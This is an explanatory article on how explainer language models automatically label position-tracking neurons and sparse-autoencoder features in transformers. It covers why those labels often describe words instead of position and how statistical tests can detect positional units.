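# Automated labelling of position-tracking neurons and features in transformers

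## What positional units are and how labels are written automatically

A positional unit is a component of a transformer language model whose activity depends mainly on where a token is in a text, and only weakly on which token it is. Some positional units are active over the first few tokens of any text and inactive afterwards. Others become more active as a sentence gets longer. A large model has far too many components for people to describe one at a time, so researchers use a second language model, called the explainer. It reads passages on which a component was active and writes a label, a short description of when the component activates. Labels for positional units are often lexical, meaning that they name words, phrases or topics instead of a position.

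### Tokens, neurons and features

Transformers read text as tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or pieces of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model receives a run of tokens at once, called its context, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it. The vector for "bat" can therefore shift from the animal meaning towards the sporting one after an attention layer adds information from "baseball" earlier in the text.

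Transformers alternate attention layers with feed-forward blocks, and in this literature a neuron is one activation in the hidden layer of a feed-forward block. When active, it adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the activation, to the residual stream. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (*Neurons in Large Language Models*, 2023) found a neuron in Meta's OPT models that activates on "weather", capitalised or not, and makes the model more likely to predict "patterns" or "conditions" next.

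Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to avoid this problem. An SAE is a second network that learns to express a model's activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large set. It computes $f = \sigma(W_{enc}x + b_{enc})$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that leaves most entries of $f$ at zero, and rebuilds the vector as $\hat{x} = W_{dec}f + b_{dec}$. Each entry of $f$ is a feature, with its own activation on every token. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that activates on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and so stands for mathematics. "Unit" refers to both neurons and features.

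Most features activate on few tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) calls a feature dense when it activates on more than 10% of tokens, and reports that some of the dense features examined in Google's Gemma 2 2B track position. The researchers suggest that because position is relevant to every prediction, the model may keep it in the residual stream all the time.

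### Why a model needs position, and where it gets it

Attention, the operation by which one token draws information from others, compares tokens by content. In plain attention, reordering the input tokens therefore reorders the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, writes this as $\mathrm{Attn}(PX) = P\,\mathrm{Attn}(X)$, where $X$ holds the token vectors and $P$ is any reordering of them. Without another source of information about word order, the model would give "dog" the same vector in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

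Models need position for more than word order. To predict a full stop, a model has to track roughly how long the sentence has run. In text with a fixed line width, such as old emails or court rulings, the next token is a newline whenever the next word would not fit. The model receives only a list of token numbers, so it has to count to work out whether the word fits.

The most direct way to supply position is a learned absolute embedding. The model learns one vector $p_i$ for each index $i$ and adds it to the token's own embedding before the first layer: $h_i = e(x_i) + p_i$. GPT-2 did this, as *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) recounts, and so did OPT. Rotary embeddings (RoPE), which most current models use in at least some layers, work inside attention instead. Attention compares two tokens by multiplying the query vector of one with the key vector of the other. RoPE first rotates each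 vector by an angle proportional to its token's index. For a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$, the two rotations partly cancel, giving $q_m^\top R((n-m)\theta)\,k_n$, so the rotations contribute only the distance $n-m$. RoPE adds nothing to the residual stream, so a neuron in the first feed-forward block of a rotary model can use only the positional information that attention has already computed, whereas the same neuron in GPT-2 can read the token's index directly from its input.

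Generative models also have a causal mask, which stops a token from attending to anything after it, and the mask alone can provide information about position. If an attention head spreads its weight evenly over every token it can see, the first token gets a weight of 1 at position 1, 1/2 at position 2 and 1/100 at position 100. The head's output therefore encodes the position, provided the first token is recognisable. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) cites a 2023 proof that the first attention layer of a model without positional encoding can recover positions exactly, though in the paper's own training runs such a model lagged behind a rotary one throughout. Voita and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter OPT model without positional encoding and still found neurons with strong positional patterns. However, it lacked neurons that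 switch on and off over alternating ranges of positions, which the ordinary version used to identify the position fairly accurately.

Current models mix these methods. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) lists Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 as using rotary encoding (RoPE) in every layer, and SmolLM3 and Command R7B as using no positional encoding in some layers. Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to *ConvPE* (2026), has none in its global layers, which attend over the whole context. In a controlled comparison of small models, Enouen and Galhotra found that removing RoPE from the global layers made the model's representation of position worse. Positional units may therefore be weaker or rarer in such models, but this is a guess, because the finding comes from linear probes, which researchers train on the whole activation vector, and isn't direct evidence about single units.

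### Four quantities a unit may track

"Position" can mean at least four different numbers. Take the text "The ferry was late. We waited on the pier." and suppose, for simplicity, that every word and full stop is one token.

| Token | Absolute position | Distance since the last boundary | Distance remaining to the next full stop | Length of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
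| ferry | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| was | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| late | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| . | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| We | 6 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| waited | 7 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| on | 8 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| the | 9 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| pier | 10 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| . | 11 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Absolute position counts from the start of the context and never resets, while distance since a boundary restarts after each boundary, such as a full stop or newline. The two columns are identical in the first sentence, so a unit whose activation climbs from "The" to "late" fits either one, and only the second sentence tells them apart. Distance since the boundary and distance remaining are also linked, because they always add up to the length of the segment. If every sentence in a corpus had the same length, a unit that counts up and a unit that counts down would be mirror images, and the activations alone couldn't show which quantity the model was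 using.

The columns also differ in whether the model can compute their values from the text so far. At "waited", it can compute the 7 and the 2, but it has to estimate the 4 and the 6 because they depend on later text, which the causal mask hides.

Sometimes the earlier text makes that estimate easy. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. In one of their prompts, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line, which ends in "called", holds 42, leaving eight. If the next word is "aluminum", which takes nine characters with its space, the model predicts a newline. "Tin" would fit because it takes only four. Gurnee and colleagues found separate families of features for the characters used so far, the line width and the characters remaining. Because these features track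 characters, plots of their activations against token counts can look noisy.

Without such a limit, the model can only forecast the remaining distance. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes on several open models. The probes could estimate the total length of an answer from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had reported a similar result. In the models that *LARFT* (2026) tested, the length of the text to come could be decoded only from about the tenth layer on, while the length of the text so far could already be decoded in the shallow layers. These results show that planned length is in the residual stream, but because a probe can combine thousands of numbers, they do not show whether any single neuron or feature tracks it.

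Few units track absolute position. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, searched SAEs trained on GPT-2 in July 2024 and found that positional features made up less than 0.1% of the features in each layer. That figure excludes features tied to sentences, paragraphs or lines. It also understates how often a labeller will encounter positional features, because a dense one activates on a large share of all tokens.

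### From activations to a label

Automated labelling at scale began in May 2023 with an OpenAI project, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 wrote and scored a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Later pipelines follow the same outline, though they have changed nearly every detail.

The labeller runs the model over a corpus and records the unit's activation on every token. A program then picks excerpts to show the explainer. These are usually either the top-activating excerpts, where the unit activates most strongly, or a sample across stronger and weaker activations. EleutherAI compared the two and found that labels written from only the top-activating excerpts were too narrow to cover the weaker cases. With either method, an excerpt cut from its context no longer shows its position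 in that context.

The next step is to prompt an explainer model for a label. Bills and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of tokens, one per line, each with its activation. EleutherAI's version keeps the running text and brackets the active tokens. For example, if the explainer is given sentences with "over the moon" and "than meets the eye" bracketed, it can answer that the feature activates on idioms. Finally, a language model tries to predict where the unit activates from the label alone, and the score measures how well its predictions match the recorded activations.

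In 2023, OpenAI reported that only a little over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent of the total, had labels scoring at least 0.8, and that the vast majority of labels scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) then tested the method's highest-confidence labels and found high error rates even among those. Because GPT-4 wrote the labels, these results are weak evidence of how well a current model would do. But one limitation that OpenAI listed does not depend on the explainer's ability. A neuron that activates on full stops might signal that the next word takes a capital letter, or it might advance a count of sentences, and a label based only on the input text does not distinguish the two.

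Falling costs spread the method and made labelling a whole SAE routine. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that its pipeline could label 1.5 million GPT-2 features for about $1,300 with an open model as explainer, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

Several kinds of labelling pipeline are in use in 2025 and 2026. The most common is still input-based, producing a label from text excerpts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, contrasts this with output-oriented pipelines, which describe what a feature contributes to the text the model generates. Output-oriented labelling may not help much with positional units, since Voita and colleagues found that the vectors strongly positional neurons add to the residual stream do not seem to favour any meaningful set of words. In agentic pipelines, the explainer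 tests its own hypothesis and revises it over several rounds. Such an explainer could in principle discover a positional role by moving the same sentence to different positions, if it has been given the tools to do so. A related kind of pipeline revises labels using counterexamples. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates the label from the feature's own representation.

Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label from any pipeline as a hypothesis about the unit, and they classify it as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples.

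### What depends on the label

People who search for features by label depend most directly on the labels being accurate. Neuronpedia, a public site with pages for a great many features, offers such a search. If a feature that tracks distance since the last full stop is labelled "pronouns that open a statement", someone searching for sentence position will miss it, while someone searching for pronouns will find it and may use it to steer a model. A high score gives limited protection against this, because the top-scoring features can change with the sample of excerpts. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) drew a fresh random sample from the same corpus and found that, on three of their four scores, the new top ten features overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance.

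In a circuit, a wrong label on one unit also distorts how readers interpret its neighbours. Gurnee and colleagues traced the newline prediction through a graph in which features for the width of the previous line and for the position in the current line feed into features for the distance to the limit. Two of the position features were active on the word "called". If an explainer had labelled them "the word 'called'", the graph would suggest that the word caused the line break, and readers would not see that the model was counting its position in the line. Researchers have mostly labelled such graphs by hand, which Keller and Eisenmann describe as a significant amount of work, so there is a strong temptation to automate the labelling.

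Auditors have the least chance of noticing that a positional feature is mislabelled. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a detector that justifies each verdict by listing the features that contributed most, along with their automatic labels. It drops features whose labels score below a threshold. If a feature that follows text length passed the threshold with a label about formal openings, the writer of a suspect essay would be told it was flagged for its phrasing when it was flagged for its length. Human review before an audit may not catch this either. Kim and colleagues built DECODE for that kind of review. Its categories for faulty labels cover a missed surface pattern, such as a shared affix, and a missed context, such as topic or tone. A reviewer who finds neither in a positional feature's excerpts could well classify it as "noisy activation",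 the category for features with no coherent pattern, and filter it out.

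## How a positional unit gets a label about words

Suppose a unit has an activation of about 5 on each of the first ten tokens of every context, whatever those tokens are, and 0 on every later token. Real units are messier. The correct label for this one would be "the first ten tokens of the context", but an automated pipeline can easily produce "start of sentence" without any step going obviously wrong.

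### From the corpus to the label

Suppose the corpus consists of news articles, every context begins at the start of an article, and each word or punctuation mark is one token. One article opens "The museum will reopen in March after repairs. Visitors must book online." The unit is active on the first ten tokens, from "The" to "Visitors". Another article opens "Storm closes northern ports. Ferry operators cancelled all Sunday sailings." The unit is again active on the first ten tokens, from "Storm" to "Sunday".

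A program selects the passages with the highest activations, which all come from the openings of articles because the unit is active only there. It crops each passage to a few tokens around an active one, leaving snippets such as "The museum will reopen" and "Storm closes northern ports". The program then prompts the explainer to identify what the marked tokens have in common. The snippets share no topic, but many contain a capital letter and the first words of a sentence, so the explainer gives the reasonable label "start of sentence".

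The label is wrong in both directions. If sentences average 20 tokens, a 128-token context has about six sentence starts, and the unit is usually active on only one or two of them. Most of the tokens it activates on, such as "March" and "repairs", don't start a sentence. The explainer doesn't get the complete record of activations, which would reveal both errors because it has zeros at every later sentence start and a cut-off after the tenth token of every context, even mid-sentence.

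### What the excerpts leave out

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses unusually short excerpts to label the features of crosscoders, relatives of the SAE that describe several layers with one set of features. The crosscoders were trained on a small model that writes children's stories. GPT-4o labelled each feature from the ten tokens with the highest activations and 15 tokens on which the feature was inactive, each shown with five tokens of text on either side.

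For the first-ten unit, this would produce snippets of at most 11 tokens, with no position index. An attentive explainer might still work out that some snippets come from the start of a text, because a token at position 3, for example, has only two tokens before it and up to five after. At positions 6 to 10, the snippet includes all five preceding tokens, so it could have come from anywhere in the text.

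A later sentence start among the 15 inactive tokens would contradict the label "start of sentence", but the set may include no such token. If the program draws the inactive tokens at random and sentences average 20 tokens, the chance that none of the 15 starts a sentence is $0.95^{15}$, or about 46%. A set with a counterexample will usually have just one, alongside ten active examples that may all seem to fit the label.

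Ranking excerpts by activation can also mislead the explainer because a real unit's activation is never perfectly flat over its preferred positions. The activation is $a = g(p) + \varepsilon$, where $g(p)$ depends only on the position $p$ and $\varepsilon$ is a small contribution from the words. If $g$ is 5 over the first ten positions and $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of 0.2, the effect of the words would be hard to see on a tuning curve, which plots mean activation against position. But at any one position, $g$ is the same in every context, so the ranking of contexts depends only on $\varepsilon$. With 36,864 contexts and a roughly normal $\varepsilon$, the top ten all lie about 3.4 standard deviations or more above the mean. The explainer then receives ten passages that share vocabulary, and it describes that vocabulary. This argument rests on arithmetic rather than an experiment,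 but it would explain why some positional features have labels about a subject such as statistics.

Sampling across weaker activations reduces this problem but can hide what a feature responds to. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes the densest features that keep recurring in SAEs trained on GPT-2 small. One is increasingly active later in the context, another is increasingly active towards the start (excluding the first token), and a third singles out the first token. The third is active on about 30% of tokens. Its activation is usually between 14.6 and 14.8 on the first token and much lower elsewhere. The lower activations look unrelated to one another, and the researchers suspect they are interference. Since each context has only one first token, a random sample of this feature's activations would consist almost entirely of the lower ones, so the top-activating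 excerpts are better evidence for this feature.

The length of the contexts also matters. Neuronpedia builds each feature's dashboard, the page that displays excerpts and statistics, from short prompts. For the layer-5 SAE of Gemma 2 2B, it used 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each, although the SAE's own context size is 1,024. It also used 128-token prompts for an SAE at layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B. The dashboards for these two SAEs therefore show no positions after 128.

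The dashboard's 128-token prompts hide little of the first-ten unit's behaviour, though they make it look active on 7.8% of tokens, compared with 1% over 1,024-token contexts. They hide more of the behaviour of slower units. If a unit's activation falls steadily from token 1 to token 1,024, only an eighth of the fall happens within the prompts, so the unit looks as though it is always on. A unit that becomes active only after token 200 looks dead.

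Short prompts may also affect which features researchers test for position. Sun and colleagues measured correlations with position over 1,024-token contexts, but they examined only dense features, those with an activation density above 10%, and took the densities from Neuronpedia. If Neuronpedia computes density over the same 128-token prompts, features that activate mostly at late positions could have fallen below the threshold and gone untested.

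### What the prompts ask for

The crosscoder researchers instructed GPT-4o to "Focus on the special words and identify any patterns in how they are used." The special words are the active tokens. The prompt lists the same word, words with similar meanings and recurring punctuation as possible patterns. Its three example answers concern the token "er" in comparative adjectives, nouns for things that contain something, and idioms with a positive sentiment. It also asks for only the main pattern, in fewer than 20 words. The prompt doesn't rule out a positional answer, and some of the resulting labels mention a place in the text, but they attach it to a word, as in a label for the pronoun "She" at the beginning of a sentence.

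The prompt also includes the statement that the unit is "only activating on a small fraction of text tokens", which is false for many positional features. On Neuronpedia, a Gemma 2 2B feature that Sun and colleagues classify as tracking absolute position is active on 99.1% of tokens. If an explainer considered the right hypothesis for such a feature, this statement would be a reason to reject it as too broad.

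In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) present a toolkit that uses SAE features to compare, cluster and search documents. They mostly reuse existing labels. When they relabel a feature, they give a language model ten documents where it was active and ten where it was not, with the active tokens marked. Their prompt suits positional units better than the crosscoder prompt because it uses documents instead of 11-token snippets and directs the model to the text before the marked tokens as well as to the tokens themselves.

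However, the same prompt includes an instruction that the end-of-sequence token "should NOT be considered as a valid feature activation". This is reasonable for a feature about dogs or tax law, where the token is only a technical marker, but it rules out the correct label for a unit that marks the end of a text. A similar rule for the first token would spoil the label of the GPT-2 feature that responds mainly to that token, since only the apparently unrelated activations would remain. The first-ten unit would keep most of its active tokens but lose the clearest sign of where the context begins.

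An explainer that is shown a boundary marker can sometimes use it. Neuronpedia's page on the labelling method that OpenAI published in 2023 shows a Gemma 2B feature that GPT-4o labelled "the beginning of a new text or document". In the displayed excerpt, the marker that opens a text appears between the end of a car listing and the words "2008 Saab". This is one example, and the feature's true role is unknown, but a rule against showing boundary markers would have hidden the evidence for that label.

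Even if the explainer gets the whole context, including the markers, and treats position as a likely explanation, it has to count tokens to label the first-ten unit correctly. Running text with brackets around the active tokens doesn't show how the model under study split the words. Ten tokens might be ten words in one excerpt and six in the next, so the bracketed runs look unequal in length. The older format of Bills and colleagues, with one token and its activation per line, makes the pattern easier to find because the unit appears as ten lines with an activation of about 5, followed by zeros. But the count is right only if the list starts at the first token of the context. If the program has cropped the start, even an explainer that counts better can't recover the index.

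### Openings do have their own vocabulary

The opening of a text looks different from the rest, which makes "start of sentence" a more tempting label. Articles tend to open with a headline, byline or date, which are full of capital letters and proper names. A lexical label for the first-ten unit, such as "headlines and author names", would therefore predict many of its activations correctly.

Children's stories are an extreme case, because so many begin with the same phrase. In the crosscoder study, one feature has the label "Opening phrases of a story, especially 'upon a time' and 'One day'". Another feature's label describes the comma after "Once upon a time". The researchers did not test these features for position, and the labels may well be right. "One day" often comes a sentence or two into a story, which suggests that the first feature responds to wording rather than absolute position.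 A third feature's label describes words that often come before "Once upon a time", so at least some of these stories do not start at the first token of the context. Still, a unit that was active on the first few tokens of every story would produce very similar excerpts.

How strongly position and wording are linked depends on how the program divides the corpus into contexts. If every context starts at the top of a document, the first ten tokens are usually a headline or an opening sentence. If the program instead joins documents end to end and cuts the result into equal lengths, most contexts begin mid-sentence. Some of Neuronpedia's excerpts for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2B cross a document boundary, so contexts there can contain more than one document. With contexts cut from joined documents, the first-ten unit would activate mostly on sentence fragments. The explainer would then be unlikely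 to label it "start of sentence" and would have to find some other pattern, perhaps a topic that several fragments happen to share.

### Labels drawn from the tokens a unit promotes

Since the excerpts are poor evidence, a labeller might look at the unit's output instead. Each SAE feature has a decoder vector $d$, the direction it adds to the reconstructed residual stream. The model multiplies its final residual vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The product $W_U d$ therefore estimates which next tokens the feature promotes or suppresses, assuming later layers leave $d$ unchanged.

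That assumption suits a feature whose main effect is to make a particular word more likely. A positional feature in an early layer may instead supply a number that later layers use, for example to estimate whether a sentence is due to end. The direction $d$ then matters because of how later attention heads and neurons use it. Its direct product with the vocabulary may mean nothing, even though ranking tokens by that product still gives a list of the ten most promoted.

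Sun and colleagues classify feature 4341 at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, with 20 layers after it, as tracking position in the sentence. Neuronpedia lists "initComponents", "tagHelperRunner", "SourceChecksum" and the German fragment "rungsseite" among the tokens it promotes most. An explainer given this list might well answer "programming identifiers". Feature 697 in the same model, which tracks absolute position, promotes an apostrophe, a space, a newline and a full stop, and "tagHelperRunner" and "SourceChecksum" are among the tokens it suppresses most. Neither feature seems likely to have anything to do with those identifiers. Sun and colleagues found similarly uninterpretable tokens, rarely seen in training, at the top of the lists for another group of dense features, which regulate how uncertain the model's predictions are.

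The tokens that feature 4341 suppresses are more suggestive of its positional role. They include a newline, a closing bracket with a full stop, "etc" and "thereof", which all tend to come at the end of a phrase or sentence. The feature is active at the beginning of sentences, so it would make sense for it to lower the odds of ending one. The output can therefore contain a faint sign of a positional role, but a labeller who read only the promoted tokens would miss it, and one who read both lists would probably notice it only if they already suspected the role.

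At least one newer labelling method seems to use both activations and logits (the vocabulary scores), since its name refers to both. On Neuronpedia, its label for one Gemma 2 9B feature is just a square-root sign, while the older method's label is about "explanations or definitions". The two methods also used different explainer models, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the vocabulary scores.

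### Published labels and measured roles

Researchers have measured the positional role of a few features independently of their labels. Sun and colleagues correlated features in Gemma 2 2B with distance from a full stop, a newline or the start of the context. In T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), Viacheslav Sinii and Nikita Balagansky averaged the activation of each feature in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B at every character count since the last newline.

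| Model and layer | Feature | Measured role | Published label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 | 4341 | Position in the sentence; active at sentence beginnings | "scientific terminology related to statistics and data analysis" |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 | 697 | Absolute position in the context | "terms related to price dynamics and economic relationships" |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 | 8680 | Position in the paragraph; active at paragraph beginnings | None quoted in the study |
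| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 5 | 126269 | Characters since the last newline, with a peak near 62 | None quoted in the study |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 5 | 2424, 72720 | Activation varies strongly with characters since the last newline | None quoted in the study |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 11 | 44341 | Characters since the last newline, with a peak near 69 | None quoted in the study |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 11 | 124789 | Activation varies strongly with characters since the last newline | None quoted in the study |

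The two labels in the table match the measured roles less closely than "start of sentence" would have, because neither mentions an opening, a boundary or a length.

A label about words may accurately describe the passages where a positional feature is most active and still be a bad guide to the feature as a whole. Sun and colleagues count a feature as positional if its rank correlation with the distance exceeds 0.4 in absolute value. A correlation of 0.4 would account for only 16% of the variation in ranks, so a feature can pass the threshold and still depend a good deal on words. They also measured the projection of the residual stream onto the feature's decoder vector, which has a value on every token, whereas an explainer sees only the feature's activations. Feature 4341 may therefore be most active on passages about statistics, as labelled. But it is active on 28.6% of tokens, and it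 is hard to believe that statistical terminology makes up more than a quarter of a general corpus, while no topic could account for feature 697.

T-Tech reached a similar conclusion about the character-counting features. Its report describes automatic labels as "often plausible-sounding" but finds that they miss the features' role in tracking position. Elsewhere, it describes them more mildly as "often only partially aligned" with that behaviour. The text quotes no labels, but the interactive version shows each feature's Neuronpedia panel next to its tuning curve so readers can compare them. Some features may have no label, since Neuronpedia has at least one page for the same Llama SAE without one.

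An explainer would fail to identify what a feature like 126269 tracks. At four or five characters per token, the feature's activation peaks about 12 to 15 tokens after the newline. A snippet with five tokens on either side of the marked token would leave out the newline, and the marked token can be almost any word. Even if the snippet included the newline, the explainer would have to count characters and notice that the activation rises and then falls.

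Labelling features one at a time adds to the difficulty. The 20 features that T-Tech ranked highest in each model have peaks spread over nearly the whole line, from 0 to 149 characters, so each covers only part of the count. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* notes more generally that labels for individual features may be locally accurate but miss the overall structure. An explainer given feature 126269 together with its neighbours, in order of their peaks, would be much more likely to recognise a count.

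T-Tech's comparison is limited because it draws on two kinds of text. Sinii and Balagansky measured the features on web documents that they had wrapped into 150-character lines, while the dashboards for the Llama SAE use text from SlimPajama, a general corpus in which much of the text probably has no fixed line width. A feature could help to count characters in wrapped text but respond mainly to something else in ordinary prose, in which case its label might be incomplete but not false.

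### Which causes have evidence behind them

For most of the causes, the sources document the practice, but its effect on labels is an inference. Researchers crop excerpts to five tokens on either side, ask about special words and rule out boundary markers, and Neuronpedia uses 128-token prompts. Measuring how much each of these matters would require labelling the same positional units twice with one element of the pipeline changed. Neither Sun and colleagues nor T-Tech ran that comparison.

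There is better evidence that the choice of excerpts affects the label, although it comes from a feature that is probably not positional. Sun and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label a layer-12 feature of Gemma 2 2B repeatedly, from five excerpts each time. When all five came from a single context, the labels were about specific topics, such as the band Greta Van Fleet or a series of novels. When they came from different contexts, the labels were generic, for example "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". Sun and colleagues suspect that the feature tracks whichever topic is current in the text. The feature was the same throughout, but the labels changed with the excerpts, and Gemini found a verbal pattern every time.

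The label also depends on the explainer model. Neuronpedia's method page shows three labels for one Gemma 2B feature next to the same displayed excerpt, which includes the journal title *Science of the Total Environment*. GPT-4o wrote "names of places or locations", and GPT-4 Turbo also wrote about places. GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, wrote about economic agreements or negotiations. GPT-4o mini also wrote the labels for features 4341 and 697, so a weak explainer may have caused some of their error. A current model might at least avoid inventing a topic.

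None of these studies measured how often positional units get lexical labels. T-Tech says "often" but gives no count. The two Gemma 2 2B labels both miss the positional role, but Sun and colleagues chose those features to illustrate position tracking, so they are not a random sample. Even in a random sample, two misses out of two would be compatible with a true error rate as low as about 22%. Counting would take little work, because the correlation test already produces a list of positional features in Gemma 2 2B, and someone could check how many of their published labels mention position.

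## Testing a unit for absolute position

A labeller can test a unit for absolute position without reading any excerpts, using only each token's index in the context and whether the unit was active on it. Voita and colleagues arrived at the usual version of this test partly by accident. While counting neurons that never activate in OPT models, they noticed some that were inactive everywhere except at the first few positions, whatever the text was about. Those neurons behave much like the first-ten unit described above.

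### Running the test

The labeller first collects contexts of the model's full length, which is 2,048 tokens for OPT. Voita and colleagues used three sources that share little vocabulary: Wikipedia, computer code and a set of mathematics problems. With only one source, position and wording are easy to confuse. For example, a unit that responds to import statements would look positional in code, because they come at the top of many files. Starting the contexts at random points in documents also helps, because the first index then doesn't always hold a headline or a licence notice.

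For each index $p$, the labeller then computes $f_p$, the share of contexts in which the unit was active at that index. With 1,000 contexts, the standard error of each share is at most 1.6 percentage points. Plotting $f_p$ against $p$ gives an on-off version of the tuning curve. Separate curves for each source are useful because, if the curves for Wikipedia and code have the same shape, the words are unlikely to be responsible for that shape.

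Mutual information condenses the curve into one number:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p \ln\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\ln\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right]$$

Here $T$ is the context length, $f$ is the average of $f_p$ over all indices (the share of all tokens on which the unit is active) and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. A term that starts with a zero counts as zero. The bracket is zero when the unit is exactly as active at index $p$ as it is on average, and it grows with the difference between the two. The sum therefore measures, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), how much knowing a token's index reduces uncertainty about whether the unit is active. The factor $1/T$ is correct only if every index is equally common, which requires all the contexts to have the same length. If the corpus contains shorter texts, the labeller has to weight each index by how often it occurs.

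In 128-token contexts, the first-ten unit has $f = 10/128$. Each of the first ten indices contributes $\ln(128/10) \approx 2.549$ to the sum, and each of the other 118 contributes $\ln(128/118) \approx 0.081$. Dividing the total by 128 gives about 0.274 nats. In 2,048-token contexts, each of the first ten indices contributes more (about 5.322), but those ten are a much smaller share of all the indices, so the result is only 0.031 nats.

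### Why a perfectly positional unit can fail

Voita and colleagues count a neuron as positional if $I$ is above 0.05. They give little reason for this threshold beyond observing that it picks out neurons whose activity depends more on position than on content. The first-ten unit passes in the short contexts and fails in the long ones, even though position completely determines its activity in both. They don't specify the base of the logarithm, but the unit fails in the long contexts whether $I$ is measured in nats (0.031) or bits (0.045).

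Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the unit's activity, $H = -f\ln f - (1-f)\ln(1-f)$, where $f$ is the fraction of tokens on which the unit is active. This entropy is small for any unit that is nearly always off or nearly always on. In 2,048-token contexts, a unit that is active only on one block of positions passes only if the block is at least 18 tokens long (12 if the cut-off is in bits). The test could therefore miss some of the neurons that prompted it.

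Dividing by the entropy fixes this. The ratio $U = I/H$ is the fraction of the uncertainty about the unit's activity that knowing the index removes. It ranges from 0 to 1, and the first-ten unit scores 1 at any context length.

| Unit | Context length | Share of tokens active | $I$ (nats) | Above 0.05? | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active on the first ten tokens | 128 | 7.8% | 0.274 | Yes | 1 |
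| Active on the first ten tokens | 1,024 | 1.0% | 0.055 | Yes | 1 |
| Active on the first ten tokens | 2,048 | 0.5% | 0.031 | No | 1 |
| Active on the first token only | 2,048 | 0.05% | 0.004 | No | 1 |
| Active on 34% of tokens in the first half and 66% in the second | Any | 50% | 0.052 | Yes | 0.08 |

The original cut-off also produces false positives. The unit in the last row passes, though knowing a token's index removes only 8% of the uncertainty about the unit's activity. Most people would not want to label it a position unit.

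The normalised score is unreliable for units that rarely activate. Suppose a unit activates exactly once in 1,000 contexts of 2,048 tokens, on an unusual surname. The formula gives $U \approx 0.49$ wherever that activation falls. A shuffle test identifies such cases. The labeller rotates the activation record of each context by a random number of positions, recomputes $U$, and repeats this a few hundred times. The surname unit scores 0.49 on every shuffle, so its real score is not evidence that it tracks position, whereas the first-ten unit's score drops sharply. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) reports a comparable check on attention heads, with 500 random permutations for each head.

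A cut-off of 0.5 on $U$ would be a reasonable starting point, since position then accounts for at least half of the uncertainty. The cut-off is still arbitrary, and a labeller learns more from the shape of the curve than from either number.

### Units without a clear on and off

In OPT, an inactive neuron has a value of exactly zero, so it is clear when a neuron is active. GPT-2 uses a smoother function that gives inactive neurons small negative values, and researchers usually count any value above zero as active. In Llama and Qwen models, a neuron's value is the product of two numbers and can be strongly negative or strongly positive, so the labeller has to decide what counts as active. The score depends on that decision.

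Dense features are a harder case. Feature 697 of Gemma 2 2B, for example, is active on 99.1% of tokens. At that density, its mutual information with position can't be more than about 0.051 nats, because nearly all its information about position is in how strongly it activates. For such units, the share of variance that position explains is a better measure:

$$R^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_p(\bar{a}_p)}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}$$

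The numerator is the variance of the tuning curve, where $\bar{a}_p$ is the mean activation at index $p$. The denominator is the variance of the activation over all tokens. The first-ten unit scores about 0.998 in 128-token contexts, even if the words add a little noise (a standard deviation of 0.2 against an activation of 5). *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) used a similar variance measure to test whether neurons respond to particular letters, words or grammatical categories, but used mutual information for position.

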